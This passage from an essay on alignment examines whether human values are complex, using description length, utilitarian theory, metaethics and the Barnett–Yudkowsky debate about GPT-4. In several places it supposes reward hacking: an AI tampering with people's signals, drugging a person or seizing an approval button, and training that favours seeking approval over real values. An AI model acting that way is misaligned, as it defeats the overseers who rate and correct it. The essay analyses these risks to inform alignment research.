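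Fragility matters most for an agent that acts on its criterion. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system which maximises a function of some variables will often push the others to extreme values. Someone who only judges ordinary cases rarely meets cases like the dolls. A powerful maximiser looks for the cases that score highest on its criterion, and these may be unlike anything in its training set. A criterion that is probably approximately correct about ordinary cases could therefore be quite safe for judging them but dangerous to maximise.

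### One standard behind many rules

Utilitarians have long had another explanation of why ordinary morality looks complicated, which is that its many rules may all serve a single goal. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people need secondary rules, such as those against murder and theft, in the way that travellers need signposts.

Henry Sidgwick tried to show this in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) by examining the rules of common-sense morality one by one. He found them vague, full of exceptions and liable to conflict. He argued that the exceptions tend to fall where following the rule would do less good, and that people who are unsure which rule to follow often consider the effects on happiness. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow general principles they learned growing up. At the critical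 level, which requires more time and information than they usually have, they use a utilitarian standard to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them.

On this account, most of the variety in moral rules comes from the variety of circumstances. We can put this in terms of description length. If a program can work out the best rules from a standard and a description of the circumstances, then

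$$K(\text{rules}) \le K(\text{standard}) + K(\text{circumstances}) + c,$$

where $K$ is description length and $c$ is the length of the instructions for working them out. A long code of rules could owe nearly all its length to facts about how people live, such as how often they lie and how much they depend on each other's promises.

In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Dai similarly warns against assuming that complex values must lead to a complex future. He imagines an alien with all of a typical human's values plus an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with matter that experiences pleasure. If the alien succeeds, his complex values will have produced a simple future.

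Dai adds that simple values can lead to complex outcomes. A participant in the discussion gave the example of winning at Go, a simple goal that has led to elaborate programs. Another replied that such outcomes only look complicated, since a short program could in principle check every option and pick the best. That is true if the options also have a short description, but real-world options may take an enormous number of bits to describe. So we can't infer complex values from the complexity of the cities, laws or customs people have created.

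Sidgwick's evidence about where people make exceptions is weak evidence for utilitarianism over pluralism, because a pluralist like Ross can accept most of it. If happiness is one good among several, it will often decide a case in which the other considerations are unclear or evenly balanced. The theories differ more clearly over cases like Transplant, where utilitarians have to say that people are following a generally useful rule even though it doesn't serve its purpose there.

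The standard itself also needs more than a definition of happiness and a choice between the total and the average. In the discussion with Dai, a critic listed other questions that any precise utilitarianism has to answer:

- Does running two copies of the same mind double its happiness?
- Is a program ten times as happy if it stores a number ten times as large as its reward?
- How should we compare worlds that contain infinitely many people?

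The answers seem independent of each other, and changing one can completely change what the theory recommends. The critic added that generations of utilitarians haven't produced a version precise enough to program. Dai thought this was weak evidence, because until recently few of them had any reason to try.

These questions threaten the practical advantages of a simple theory more than its shortness. Answering twenty independent questions with four possible answers each would add only 40 bits to the theory, but there would be about a trillion versions to choose from, and the wrong one might be disastrous. The theory would grow much longer if an answer required a long definition, such as a definition of which physical processes count as pleasure. Dai also noted that even if every precise theory of value is complicated, that doesn't show that human values are much more complicated than a single-minded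 concern for pleasure.

### Short procedures with long results

Values might also be complex at one level and simple at another. The principle "give people as much as possible of what they want" is short, but describing what a particular person wants could take a book. Under this principle, what the person wants is a fact about the case, like the number of people on a trolley track.

Yudkowsky, in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, draws a similar distinction between the length of a full specification of value and the length of a program that could find that specification by studying the world. All the information needed to specify human values must in some sense be in human brains, since people can't talk about anything their brains don't point to. A program that knew how to read it off might be quite short. If $C$ is the criterion, $W$ is a full description of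 the world and $G$ is the program, then

$$C = G(W), \qquad K(C \mid W) \le K(G) + c.$$

$K(C)$ could be huge while $K(C \mid W)$ is small. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason to think that the shortest such $G$ is long, but he says nobody has proposed a satisfactory one, even in outline. A rule such as "something good happened if people smiled" might work on a small scale and fail badly on a larger one. People's signals also contain mistakes, and a powerful system could tamper with them.

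A stranger example shows that his thesis isn't purely about description length. He allows that a simple machine with perhaps 100 internal states might identify what is valuable by re-running the whole history of evolution until it produces a species enough like us. The instructions for a standard Turing machine of that size take up about 1,700 bits, or a little over 200 bytes. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so if the machine existed, human values would have a description length of about 200 bytes, and the thesis would be false as a claim about Kolmogorov complexity.

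Yudkowsky excludes the machine because it would need an absurd amount of computing power and would create and discard billions of intelligent species, which would be an atrocity. He counts the thesis as true if no short specification is *reliably knowable* through acceptable and workable ways of developing AI. This condition is sensible for someone who wants to build safe AI, but it makes access part of the definition of complex values. His thesis would still be true if a short specification existed but nobody could find or run it.

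### Two ways to divide 450 bits

A learner can't separate the complexity of the values from the complexity of people's mistakes just by finding the shortest program that reproduces people's verdicts. The program has two parts, a criterion and an error model, and its total length doesn't determine how long each part is.

| Account of the verdicts | Criterion | Error model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
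| Simple values that mistakes hide | 50 bits | 400 bits | 450 bits |
| Complex values that people judge well | 430 bits | 20 bits | 450 bits |

Suppose two accounts of people's moral judgements reproduce every verdict. One might be a utilitarian's, with a long list of situations in which people misjudge, and the other a pluralist's, which treats most items on that list as duties. A reluctance to kill one patient to save five takes about the same number of bits to describe whether we call it a bias or a duty, so the two accounts are about the same length. A learner that halves an account's probability for each extra bit will therefore give them about the same probability.

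Collecting more verdicts won't help us choose between the accounts, because they agree on every verdict. Psychology can help less than we might expect, because the same findings could shorten both accounts equally. Suppose researchers discover facts about human emotions from which a program could derive 380 of the 400 bits in the utilitarian's error model. Given those facts, her account takes only 70 bits. But the same facts may explain the reactions that the pluralist counts as duties. If the program can also derive 380 bits of his criterion from them, his account takes 70 bits too.

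The total still counts against any account that needs 2,000 bits to do the same job. To choose between accounts of similar length, the learner needs a normative assumption, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's learner does. She might assume, for example, that a reaction is a mistake if people disown it when they learn what causes it.

### What would make one division correct

Whether that assumption is reasonable depends partly on metaethics, which studies what moral judgements are about and what, if anything, makes them true. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can establish his thesis conclusively without settling on a fairly precise metaethics.

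On one view, moral judgements try to describe a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and case judgements are evidence about it that may be unreliable. The 50-bit criterion could then be correct even if everyone rejected it after a lifetime of reflection, just as a simple law of physics could be true without anyone discovering it. This view allows a simple criterion to stay hidden, but it makes access much harder to secure, because we can't check our judgements against the fact itself.

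Evolution makes the difficulty worse. If moral reactions spread because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, they would track independent moral facts only by coincidence, unless something connects those facts to survival and reproduction. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider how such debunking arguments bear on attempts to align AI with the right values.

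On another view, the moral criterion is whatever people would accept after ideal reflection. Their idealised judgements make the criterion true, rather than being evidence for it. The 50-bit criterion is then correct only if reflection would lead people to it. If people would keep their duties and attachments after reflection, a simpler criterion that overrode them would be false. The evolved origin of people's reactions is less of a threat on this view, because reflection has to start from some reactions, and people can discard the ones they no longer endorse.

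This second view doesn't imply that values are complex. Dai's idealised self might end up with very few values. The view also turns the question into a partly empirical one about what people would conclude after ideal reflection, although choosing the conditions for that reflection requires a normative assumption. If people's conclusions depend on where they start, there may be several criteria, some short and some long.

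Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to accurately understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. It treats accuracy and widespread agreement as separate requirements. If what makes the future good is a fact independent of what people think, everyone could agree after reflection and still be wrong. But if ideal reflection determines the answer, they could be wrong only if their conditions fell short of the ideal.

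### What language models changed

Language models have added new evidence to this debate, although people disagree about how to interpret it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, had expected it to be hard to write down a function that rates outcomes roughly as people would, mainly because human values are complex. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and would say which was which when asked. Barnett concluded that the researchers should consider this part of the problem easier than they had thought.

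Barnett argued that programmers can inspect GPT-4's answers, and so could use them as a rating function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected machines never to understand them. In his view, the complexity of value shows only that a machine has to learn human values because nobody can program them by hand.

Barnett also thought it fair to judge GPT-4 against ordinary human judgement. In an essay about badly worded wishes, Yudkowsky had imagined someone who asks a device to move his mother away from a burning building but doesn't specify that she should arrive alive. Yudkowsky added that a finite message, though not a small one, could describe all the judgements a person would make. Barnett took this to mean that the values Yudkowsky had in mind are the ones already in an ordinary person's head.

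Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a very intelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the complexity matters because it makes it harder to give a machine the right *preferences*, and that success at prediction is progress on a different, easier task. He compared that success to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be a real part of the machine if anyone could build one, but improving them doesn't solve the problem that prevents building it.

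In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay about wishes, saying it was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, not what machines could predict. Barnett answered that a function that rated outcomes reliably would make that complexity much less important, because a machine would need only a short instruction to maximise the function's output. Yudkowsky objected that any such function has to exist physically. If it consisted of a person pressing a button, for example, a machine might learn to drug the person or seize the button. He added that even a perfect rating device wouldn't make the values themselves simpler.

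One participant in the debate summed up Barnett's position as the claim that "call GPT and ask it what's good" is now a short description of human values. A sceptic answered that "dial a random number and ask whoever picks up" is just as short. Someone else thought this comparison unfair, because a person on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the situation, while a language model could be part of the system it advised.

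These instructions are short only for someone who already has the language model or the telephone network. GPT-4 is a program of many billions of bits that gives roughly human verdicts. Its size sets a very loose upper limit on the description length of those verdicts, and a much shorter program might also give them. Barnett claims only that a machine can learn the verdicts, so his argument doesn't require them to be simple.

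Another participant argued that a better model of the world shortens the description of rival goals as well as that of human values, and that training may favour whichever goal has the shorter description. Suppose that, given a good model of the world, "do what people value" takes 60 bits to describe and "do what people will approve of" takes 40. Both are short, but if both fit the training, a learner that halves a goal's probability for each extra bit will assign the second about a million times the probability of the first.

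The complexity of human values may also matter less to Yudkowsky's larger argument than he thinks. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* argues that because human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, a random AI is very unlikely to share them. A critic pointed out that the conclusion would follow even if human values were fairly simple. Fifty random bits have only about one chance in $10^{15}$ of matching a particular 50-bit goal. If training gives programmers some control over a machine's goals, what matters is how precise that control is, and it could be too imprecise for a short goal as well as for a long one.

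Even if GPT-4 predicted every human verdict, its predictions would fit both rows of the 450-bit table. Programmers could ask it which reactions are duties and which are mistakes, but if it had learned only to predict what people say, it would answer by predicting what people say about their own mistakes.
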